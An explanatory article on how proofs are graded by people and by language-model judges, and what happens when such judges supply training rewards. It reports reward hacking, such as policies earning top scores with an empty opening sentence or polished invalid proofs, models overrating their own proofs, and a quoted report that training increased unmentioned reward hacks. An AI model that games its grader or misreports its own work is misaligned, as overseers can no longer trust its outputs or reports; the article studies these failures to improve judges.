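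Pearson Edexcel's 2025 paper has another way to keep style from compensating for bad mathematics. Examiners give its few extra marks for style only to complete solutions or, on the longer questions, to solutions that have already scored highly. In the question about √5, a solution can earn the style mark only if it is fully correct and succinct and explains the zero cases well, so the flawed proof cannot earn it.

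Style in a proof also matters because it can make the proof easier to check. The top level of a UMass Lowell rubric (2021) describes writing that makes mathematical correctness simple to evaluate. By that standard, a smooth sentence that hides a missing step is bad style, but the reader has to notice the missing step before marking the sentence down.

### Comparing scripts in pairs

Marking schemes are one way to make judgements consistent, but comparative judgement does without them. Judges see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, turns many such choices into a score for each piece. This is the closest human parallel to preference labels, and reward models use the same mathematics.

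The main advantage of comparing proofs rather than scoring them is that a strict judge and a lenient one can make the same choice. If one professor gives two proofs 8 and 6 while another gives them 6 and 4, both still rank the first proof higher. Comparison removes some of the spread that Moore found, but it can't help when judges disagree about which error is worse.

Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) used comparative judgment to score short statements by mathematicians and students about what a proof is, and reported evidence that the scores were reliable and valid. In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) had judges compare summaries of a proof and examined how the results related to proof comprehension. Judges valued references to the proof's method. A good summary would normally mention the method, but a person can name it without being able to justify the steps.

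Reliability here means that a different group of judges would produce similar scores. The validity of a test, unlike the validity of an argument, means that its scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Scores can be reliable without being valid, because judges can agree almost perfectly while assessing the wrong quality.

For example, suppose a judge's score for a proof is the sum of its logical quality, its polish and some random variation. Logical quality and polish are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, while the random part has a variance of 4. Two judges' scores would correlate at only 0.33. Averaging 20 judges cuts the random variance to 0.2, so the scores of two such panels would correlate at 0.91. But a panel's score would correlate with logical quality at only 0.67. Collecting labels from more judges could not raise this above 0.71, because averaging reduces the random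 variation but not the judges' shared taste for polish.

The studies of statements and summaries don't show how much that shared taste affects comparisons of proofs. To find out, researchers could include pairs of one valid but awkward proof and one polished but invalid proof. If reliable panels often chose the polished proof, the method would be measuring something other than validity.

### Testing whether the writer understands

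Proof comprehension tests ask a student questions about a proof instead of marking one the student wrote. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues set out a model for such tests in 2012, with seven kinds of question. Three concern particular lines: what the terms mean, what role a statement plays in the argument, and what justifies it. The other four concern the whole proof: summarising its main idea, dividing it into parts, applying its method elsewhere, and illustrating it with an example. In 2017, the researchers described developing short multiple-choice tests for three proofs and checking their reliability.

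For the valid proof about multiples of 3 in the Seldens' study, a marker might ask why it's enough to consider numbers of the form 3*k* + 1 and 3*k* + 2, or which line fails with 4 in place of 3. Someone who had memorised the proof could repeat every line and still be unable to answer.

A judge could question a model in the same way about a proof it had written. These tests assume that the proof is valid, so a good score wouldn't show that it is, but some of the questions could still expose a flaw. For example, the judge could ask where the solution about √5 uses a fact that isn't true of 28. A writer who had omitted the zero cases would have no correct line to point to. The judge would still have to recognise a bad answer, but the question directs attention to the part that needs checking.

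### From marking schemes to rewards

Developers began using rubrics as training rewards more widely in 2025. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions using a checklist for each question. They compared adding up weighted items, which is roughly the analytic approach, with having a judge model read the whole list and give one score, which is roughly the holistic approach. Mang and colleagues applied the analytic approach to mathematics in their rubric reward model.

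The choice between an additive and a capped scheme can determine whether training makes flawed proofs more or less probable. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the √5 problem. One is a complete proof, four omit the zero cases and three stop after squaring. The training algorithm compares each score with the group average. Under the additive scheme, the average is 3.4 and the proofs that omit the zero cases get 4 marks each, so they become more probable. Under the capped scheme, the average is 2.4 and the same proofs get 2 marks each, so they become less probable.

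The additive scheme isn't always harmful. As in FAPO, training starts to discourage the flawed proofs once complete ones are common enough. Here, that happens when complete proofs raise the average score above 4, provided the judge distinguishes them from the flawed ones.

A cap also makes a judge's mistakes more harmful. If a judge overlooks a correct treatment of the zero cases, a valid proof loses one mark under the additive scheme but three under the capped one. The larger penalty therefore helps only if the judge can tell proofs that treat the zero cases correctly from proofs that don't.

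The main danger is that a judge using a rubric will reward the appearance of each required element. The official scheme for the √5 problem gives a mark if the student has "dealt with" *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 at some point. A human examiner would expect an argument. But if a model wrote "the cases *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 are trivial", a judge looking for a mention of zero might give the mark, even though the same sentence would fit just as well into the false proof about 28.

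More specific criteria help. The rubric could require the solution to show that 5 = 7*b*² has no integer solution. The same step would fail for 28, because 28 = 7*b*² has the solution *b* = 2. But the judge must still check the reason the model gives, and a very specific criterion can penalise a valid proof that takes another route. Rebelsky (2026), in *Grading proofs*, says this is one thing that makes marking hard for lecturers, because students' unexpected approaches don't fit a fixed pattern.

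Exam boards deal with unexpected answers by changing the mark scheme. Before marking begins, AQA's examiners look at a sample of students' scripts, discuss answers that the draft scheme doesn't cover and amend it. They refer any new kinds of answer they meet later to the lead examiner. Most students won't see the new scheme until they have finished the exam, but a model in training keeps producing new answers in response to its scores, so a rubric that fitted its first thousand solutions may not fit the next thousand. Developers would need to keep reading high-scoring solutions throughout the run and revise the rubric when they find one that earned its points without a valid argument.

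## How well do automated judges detect invalid proofs?

A training run produces far more responses than people can mark, so developers use language models as judges. Researchers test these judges by comparing their verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same proofs. The best judges agree with experts about pass or fail nearly as often as experts agree with each other, but they are less reliable at giving partial credit. A judge with a high rate of agreement can also still accept many invalid proofs.

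### Pass or fail

IMO-GradingBench (Luong et al., 2025) contains 1,000 attempts at 30 Olympiad-style problems, each scored from 0 to 7 by an expert. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tests three cheap, openly available models on it. The models received a reference solution to each problem but not its marking scheme. A proof passed if the expert gave it a 6 or 7, so 341 passed and 659 failed. The error counts below are calculated from the published rates.

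| Judge | Agreement with experts | False acceptances | False rejections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 63 | 64 | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 120 | 38 | 71.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 183 | 16 | 64.0% | 95.3% |
| Fail everything | 65.9% | 0 | 341 | none | 0% |

Precision is the share of a judge's passes that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed. The false acceptance rate is the share of the experts' fails that the judge passed. This rate was 10% for DeepSeek, 18% for GPT-OSS and 28% for Gemma. DeepSeek and Gemma are only seven points apart on agreement, but Gemma falsely accepted nearly three times as many proofs.

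A judge that fails every proof agrees with the experts 65.9% of the time, so raw agreement makes every judge look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance a judge achieves. DeepSeek and the experts each passed about 34% of the proofs, so they would agree about 55% of the time by chance. DeepSeek's kappa is therefore (87.3 − 55)/(100 − 55), or about 0.72, compared with 0 for a judge that fails every proof.

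Precision also depends on the share of proofs that are good. If DeepSeek kept the same error rates on a set where 5% of proofs deserved to pass, 31% of its passes would be correct. A model working on problems it can rarely solve would produce a set like this, so most of the proofs a judge passes in training can be bad even if the judge looks precise on a benchmark.

More expensive judges did little better on these verdicts. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. GPT-OSS averaged 85.1% over four runs at about a hundredth of Claude's price. The two expensive models did rank the proofs by quality more accurately. Grayzel warns that none of these judges can certify a proof. Even among the proofs that all three cheap models passed, the experts had failed about one in seven.

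### How often do experts agree?

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges labelled 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. The judges had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or come close to selection. About a tenth of the proofs received labels from two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The research mathematicians in the earlier studies more often disagreed about standards, but the judges here worked from written guidelines on which omissions to allow.

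On 292 test proofs, GPT-5 matched the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts. Dekoninck and colleagues call this human-level judging. Older or less specialised models did much worse. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%, below the 64% a judge would get by rejecting every proof. Training on the human labels raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 70.7% to 83.8%.

The comparison with people is less reliable than it seems. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from the 90.4% agreement that each person was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that people make mistakes independently. But when a flaw is subtle, two people can easily both miss it. They then agree, and the proof enters the dataset wrongly labeled valid. A model that misses the same flaw is scored as correct.

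Models also had trouble judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, but at least 84.8% of those by each of three other models. Two of those three models were also least accurate on their own proofs. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in some judges when scoring proofs out of seven. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many but scored o3's almost exactly right. A developer who uses one model to both write and judge proofs should expect more errors than a benchmark of other models' proofs would suggest.

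Judges can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason, as did most of the students who rejected the flawed proof in Alcock and Weber's study. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had models choose the better of two responses to general requests and explain the choice. With only two options, a judge can often be right by luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but gave a flawed explanation 26% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so 44% of the time.

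### Scores out of seven

When judges give marks instead of verdicts, researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It treats a large disagreement as much worse than a small one:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared gap between two scores for the same proof}}{\text{average squared gap after shuffling one set of scores}}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose an expert and three judges score four proofs:

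| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | |
| Judge A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.96 |
| Judge B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0.27 |
| Judge C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Judge A is one point out on two proofs, so the average squared gap is 0.5. Shuffling the scores would give an average of 12.5, so Judge A's QWK is 1 − 0.5/12.5 = 0.96. Judge B puts the proofs in almost the right order, and its ordinary correlation would be 0.95, but it gives five marks to a worthless proof. QWK penalises this, but it would penalise equally severe under-marking just as much. Anyone worried about false acceptances therefore also needs to know the judge's bias, which is the average number of points by which it over-marks.

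Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested judges on proofs with planted errors. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added errors that should lose a chosen number of marks. Logical gaps were the most common errors, followed by misapplied theorems. Two experts then scored the 48 resulting solutions. Their scores had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76 and were within one point of each other on 85% of solutions.

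No model reached 0.70, a common standard for automated marking in education, even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best score was 0.53. The table shows some of the models, with each score averaged over 16 attempts.

| Judge | QWK with reference and scheme | Bias | QWK without them | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning) | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0.42 | −1.46 |
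| GPT-5 | 0.59 | +0.98 | 0.48 | −0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (better of two settings) | 0.55 | +1.17 | 0.40 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 0.49 | +1.33 | 0.39 | +1.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 | +1.50 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.81 |

The newest of these models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones now exist, so current judges may do better than these figures suggest. With only 48 solutions, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is a better judge than another.

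GPT-5-mini did better without the marking scheme than with it. Ospanov and colleagues found that the scheme led smaller models to award most of the points on every line. The previous section describes this danger with rubrics.

The team also built a grading method, MABGrader, in which a model argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each argument is, and returns most often to marks whose arguments it has rated highly or that it has rarely tried. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's QWK to 0.63, from a best of 0.46 with majority voting, and cut its bias to +0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's QWK stayed at 0.66. The method needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it wouldn't help with an open problem.

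### What a reference solution and marking scheme add

Ma and colleagues tested the same kinds of help on their 435 model-written proofs, which contain natural errors instead of planted ones. Their best single judge was o3:

| What o3 could read besides the proof | Within one point of experts | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 72.8% | −0.38 |
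| Both | 76.5% | −0.01 |

Two experts' scores for the same proof differed by at most one point 87.5% of the time. The marking scheme accounted for most of the improvement in o3's grading. Without any help, o3 overscored bad proofs in particular, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too many. Ma and colleagues think it couldn't assess how much of the problem such a proof had solved.

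Removing the grading scheme and reference solution made judges more generous in this study, but made most of them harsher in the study with planted errors. The difference may come from the proofs. A correct solution with errors planted in it still contains most of the steps that the scheme rewards, so a careless judge with the scheme will find plenty to reward. A model's own failed proof can take a wrong approach from the start and still sound plausible, so a judge who doesn't know the solution has little to compare it with. Neither team tested this explanation, and their prompts and models also differed.

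Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into solutions to the same Olympiad problems. The judges' average QWK was 0.07 higher on these solutions than on the ones in which people had inserted errors, so a developer who tests a judge only on model-written errors may overestimate it.

A marking scheme helps partly by giving the judge the experts' conventions for awarding points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its scores moved further from the experts'. The new scheme could have been just as good mathematically but allocated points differently. Conventions matter less for pass-or-fail verdicts, where Dekoninck and colleagues found that adding a reference solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and changed no model's by more than 4.7.

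Cheaper judges may depend more on a reference solution. According to Grayzel, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found cheaper judges about 10% less accurate than leading ones when neither had a reference solution. Grayzel's own judges had reference solutions, and the gap disappeared. Cheaper judges could therefore work well for training on solved problems but much less well on unsolved ones.

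### Which flaws do judges miss?

Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which their best grader, a combination of five o3 runs, repeatedly differed from the experts by two points or more. The grader scored proofs too high when they followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated machinery, even if their central claims were false. It also often treated fatal errors as small gaps in justification. When it scored a proof too low, it had usually penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice, or required a justification for every tiny step.

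Confusing fatal gaps with small ones is understandable, because a missing reason looks the same on the page whether or not a good one exists. A false statement is easier to catch because a judge can test it with an example. A model acting as judge may fill in a gap for the author, as some mathematicians do.

*LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example from a logic puzzle. One model's solution concluded that a system was controlled, citing only the facts that it was operational and had dispensers. The step also needed the rule that anything operational with dispensers is controlled. A formal checker rejected the step because the rule was missing, but the judge models passed it. *LogicGraph* attributes this to judges filling in premises from context or their own knowledge.

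This is one example, so it gives no error rate. A human reader might also accept a proof that left a rule uncited if the puzzle supplied the rule. But accepting the omission would be a mistake if the missing rule were false, or if proving it were the point of the exercise, as with the students' proof that jumped from *n*·*n* = 3*x* to "3 divides *n*".

Many studies have found that judges choosing between whole responses favour longer ones, but when GPT-5-mini checked individual steps in *LUCID* (2026), it was harsher on long steps. It marked steps of more than 200 characters as correct about 30 percentage points less often than it should have, compared with 7 to 10 points for shorter steps. Long steps also tend to come late and contain calculations, so length may not be the whole cause. A model trained against such a judge could score higher by splitting its work into short lines without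 improving the argument.

### One judge or five

If one judge has to look for every kind of flaw, it may overlook some of them. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, divided the work among five. Their problems ask for the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. For example, a model might have to find the largest *C* for which

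$$a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$$

holds for all positive *a* and *b*. Trying *a* = *b* = 1 suggests that *C* is 2, which is correct, but one example can't show that the inequality always holds.

Sheng and colleagues first asked a single model to judge the answer and all the reasoning together, but its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. They replaced it with one judge for the final answer and four for particular flaws: generalising from examples, leaving logical gaps, relying on rounded numbers and miscalculating. A solution had to pass all five judges.

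The paper reports each judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The judge of examples scored 0.91, the judges of gaps and rounding each scored 0.96, and the judge of calculations scored 0.80. The paper's average of 0.93 also includes the final-answer judge, which scored 1.00 on a much easier task.

The calculation judge may be worse than its F1 score of 0.80 suggests. On 80 solutions, it had an accuracy of 0.71, precision of 0.68 and recall of 0.98, so nearly all of its 23 mistakes were false positives. If "positive" means that a solution passes, the judge passed about two thirds of the solutions with calculation errors. That reading is consistent with the main benchmark, where this judge passed 93% of solutions.

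The comparison still suggests that dividing the work among specialised judges helps, although these judges also had more detailed instructions and didn't all use the same model. Each one checks for a known kind of flaw, so a list of flaws drawn from one generation of models may miss the mistakes of the next, particularly if the next generation is trained against these judges.

### Right answers without valid proofs

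Sheng and colleagues' results also show how far final answers could overstate reasoning in 2025. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the answers right, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed all five judges. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 62.5% and 9.5%. These problems are unusually easy to guess, since always choosing the most common relation gets 26% of the relation questions right. The low scores also depend on the judges, which may have rejected some valid solutions.

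People checked the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, and the gap there between correct answers and valid proofs was smaller and varied between models. On recent competition problems with final answers, also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two had similar scores on answers alone. On MATH-500, an easier collection, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found hardly any right answers with invalid reasoning. These figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today, because they all describe models from 2025 or earlier and models have since become much better at writing proofs.

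### Does a right answer excuse bad steps?

A judge could make the same mistake as an answer checker and accept invalid reasoning because the final answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this tendency, which it calls "fallacy oversight", among the biases to test. Developers often give judges the right answer. One grading prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) includes a reference solution with the only acceptable final answer, though it also tells the judge to accept other valid ways of reaching it.

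*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a test of whether judges notice bad reasoning behind a correct answer. Each item pairs a correct response to an easy question about an image with a copy that has one error planted in its reasoning but the same final answer. To pass, the judge has to prefer the original. A judge that looked only at final answers would have to guess. But seeing the two versions together may draw attention to the altered line, so a judge could do well on this test and still accept the flawed response when it appears alone.

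A more direct test would show judges the same flawed steps with a right answer and with a wrong one, and ask only whether the steps are valid. If judges accepted the steps more often when the answer was right, the answer would be influencing them. The wrong answer would have to follow from the steps at least as naturally as the right one, or judges could have a good reason to reject that version.

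Indirect evidence is mixed. DeepSeek's researchers reported that models trained on final answers often accept flawed proofs, but in Mang and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught nearly all the flawed positives. In the Open Proof Corpus, giving judges the reference solution hardly changed their accuracy. This suggests that knowing the answer didn't make them much more lenient overall, but accuracy counts both kinds of error, so fewer false rejections could have offset more false acceptances.

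## What happens when a judge of reasoning becomes the training target?

The judges in those tests marked fixed sets of proofs. In training, the judge's verdicts affect what the policy writes next, so a mistake the judge rarely makes at first can become common. The danger is greatest when valid proofs are scarce. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, an NVIDIA-led team had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41, an accuracy of about 85%, but passed the other seven. If a training run had used these verdicts as rewards, every rewarded proof would have been invalid. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution didn't solve the problem, and neither did taking a majority vote over five judgements.

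### High scores and almost no right answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME, using only the scores of a process reward model, with no check on final answers. They did this with two openly available process reward models. Skywork's model estimates how likely a solution is to succeed, and the team used its estimate at the last step as the reward. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest score any step received.

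| Process reward model | Parameters | Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 1.5 billion | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Qwen | 7 billion | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. When trained against Skywork's model, the policy learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. When trained against Qwen's, it learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score was perfect.

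Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, has a similar weakness. A ten-step solution with each step scored at 0.95 gets about 0.60, while one safe sentence can get 0.95 or more. This does little harm when a judge chooses among serious attempts, but a policy in training can learn to stop making serious attempts. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process judging with a check on the final outcome. Such a check would have rejected the empty text, though it would still pass correct answers reached by invalid reasoning.

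To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, the team reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained one, and rewording lowered the trained policy's reward to 0.472. The team attributes the lost 0.169 points, 43% of the total gain of 0.395, to style. The other 57% could come from other features that survive rewording, such as the order of the steps, rather than from better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved.

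A test before training could easily have missed this problem, because ordinary solutions may seldom contain the phrases that a judge overvalues. Training makes those phrases more common. When the team reworded ordinary solutions, the scores from a larger version of Skywork's model fell by only 0.02 on average, and a developer might have concluded from this that style didn't affect the judge's scores.

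Being better at spotting bad steps didn't protect Qwen's model either. Inserting an unfounded assumption into a solution lowered the score it gave by 0.78 on average, compared with 0.15 for the larger Skywork model. Yet training against Qwen's model produced emptier text than training against Skywork's, because a policy that makes no claims gives the judge no errors to find.

The models were small, and the policy could solve almost none of the problems at the start, so training had few valid solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy working on easier problems might have learned some mathematics before it learned to exploit the judge.

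### Checking the checker

DeepSeekMath-V2 was a more ambitious attempt to train a model on a reasoning judge's verdicts. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap got 0.

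They then trained a judge, which they called the verifier, to list a proof's faults and give it a score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier's reward, provided it used the right format, was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This applies outcome judging to the judge itself. The verifier's score is its conclusion and its list of faults is its justification, but only the score affected the reward. If an expert had given a proof 0, the verifier could also give it 0, cite a fault that didn't exist, and receive full reward, so training did not reward it for reporting real faults.

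To correct this, experts marked the verifier's analyses according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. The team used these marks to train a second model, the meta-verifier, and changed the verifier's reward to a product:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

An analysis with the right score but an entirely invented fault now earns a reward of 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. If the team had averaged the last two terms, the analysis would still have earned half the reward.

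The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself measured this quality, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier accepts. But if the improvement is real, it is useful even without more accurate scores, because revising a proof requires identifying its errors.

### Paying the model to admit mistakes

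Shao and colleagues next trained a proof-writing model, the generator, using the verifier's scores as rewards. They found that when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the quality of this self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the generator's own score, and *m* is the quality of the self-assessment. The response must also follow the required format. The rewards below assume that *m* is 1.

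| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model that can't prove the theorem does better by admitting it than by bluffing, whereas the capped marking scheme for the √5 problem gave two marks for either.

However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which can be wrong. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, so *s* is 1. A generator that gives the proof a perfect score can receive a reward of 1.00, but one that detects the flaw and gives itself 0 receives only 0.76. The reward therefore discourages the generator from reporting flaws that the verifier can't detect.

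Training on a model's written reasoning can also make the model less open about its faults. In a small run of this kind, which wasn't part of any production model, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. Experts couldn't label enough of them, and the team developed an automatic procedure:

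1. The verifier writes many independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the model reviews that report several times, and a majority of the reviews must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof the lowest score that any analysis gave it, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

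This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgement. The team could automate this work because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one.

Repeated analysis works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, 32 analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier can't detect the flaw at all, the proof gets a label of 1. The next verifier trains on that label and learns to accept the same flaw.

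### What the experts found

In the final system, one model both wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses to check each one. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
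| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score that year was 90. These results are strong evidence that a policy trained on a model's verdicts can learn to write valid arguments, because people did the marking instead of the model that supplied the rewards. When the generator fully solved a problem, its proof passed all 64 checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own work.

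The experts saw only the best proofs from a very large search, so their marks don't show how often the verifier accepted invalid proofs during training. They also don't separate the effects of the meta-verifier, the reward for self-assessment and the search. In another comparison, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on single attempts at 91 problems. DeepSeek's own verifier marked those attempts, which gave an advantage to the model trained to satisfy it.

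### Does training teach a judge mathematics?

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, from an NVIDIA-led team, reports a less encouraging result. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter judge on human labels from the Open Proof Corpus, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the label. On a separate set of 204 competition proofs, the judge's precision rose from 22.9% to 54.0%, while its recall fell only from almost 100% to 94.6%.

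The team also tested it on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of the solutions had the right answer, so a judge that passed solutions at random would have a precision of about 50%. Training raised precision only from 60.4% to 62.6%, a change within the normal variation between runs. The following counts, calculated from the published precision and recall, show what changed:

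| | Passed, of 100 with right answers | Passed, of 100 with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67 | 44 |
| After training | 17 | 10 |

The judge had become much stricter, but it was hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the extra strictness may be justified, because some solutions with right answers were probably flawed positives. But if the judge had become better at finding invalid steps, its precision should have improved, since nearly every solution with a wrong answer contains an invalid step.

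The team suspects that the judge mainly learned to recognise stylistic problems, such as missing justifications, and to pass a more realistic share of proofs. They think improving its judgement of the mathematics would take more training and harder proofs. This is a hypothesis, since the experiment didn't isolate what the judge had learned.

A judge can beat GPT-4.1 on the Open Proof Corpus without understanding any mathematics. One rule rejects every proof for a problem that mentions a triangle, accepts the remaining proofs if they contain three dashes in a row, and rejects everything else. It matched the human verdicts 65.1% of the time. The rule works because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use dashes to separate sections. A judge that learned this rule would look moderately competent on the benchmark, but a policy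 trained against it would learn to insert dashes.

*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with rewarding a judge only for its verdict. The judges wrote long analyses that ended in a pass or a fail, and even a random guess was right half the time. Training therefore sometimes rewarded analyses that repeated themselves, went in circles or ended abruptly. When these flaws appeared and the team didn't remove them, the model often deteriorated severely within five to ten training steps.

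The team added another model to withhold rewards from such analyses. It flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of them in one sample, and in manual checks it was about 96% accurate on both normal and abnormal text. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it doesn't check whether the reported faults exist, so a coherent analysis that invented a fault could still earn full reward.

How training weighted long and short analyses also caused problems. One standard method gives each response the same total weight, so each token counts for more in a short response. Early in training, the judges often accepted proofs too easily and wrote little when they did, and this method pushed them towards almost empty analyses. Another standard method gives every token the same weight, so longer responses have more influence. This led to repetitive padding. A mixture of the two methods kept the length stable.

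With these changes, training raised the judges' accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs from 71.6% to 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 82.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. The team also reported how often the smaller model caught different faults in the 97 invalid proofs.

| Fault | Share of invalid proofs | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
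| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Incomplete reasoning | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented result | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

Combining these figures with the overall accuracy shows that the judge's false acceptances fell from about 56% to 43% of invalid proofs, while its false rejections stayed near 10% of valid ones. The judge became better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, not just stricter. If a developer used it to train a policy, many of the invalid proofs it still accepted would earn full reward.

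Some of the improvement may also depend on style. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the test proofs in other styles, the gain from training shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 1.5 for forum posts, 2.5 for research articles and 3.3 for textbooks. Accuracy still rose in every style, which they present as evidence of robustness. But rewriting a proof shouldn't change its validity, so a judge that had learned only about validity should have kept more of the gain.

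### Training a judge against an opponent

A judge trained on a fixed collection of mistakes may not recognise new ones. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, instead trained a judge of steps against a model that kept producing new errors. This opponent took a correct step from a reference solution and tried to change it into an incorrect step that the judge would accept. The two models trained in turn, with these rewards:

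| Altered step | Judge's verdict | Opponent's reward | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

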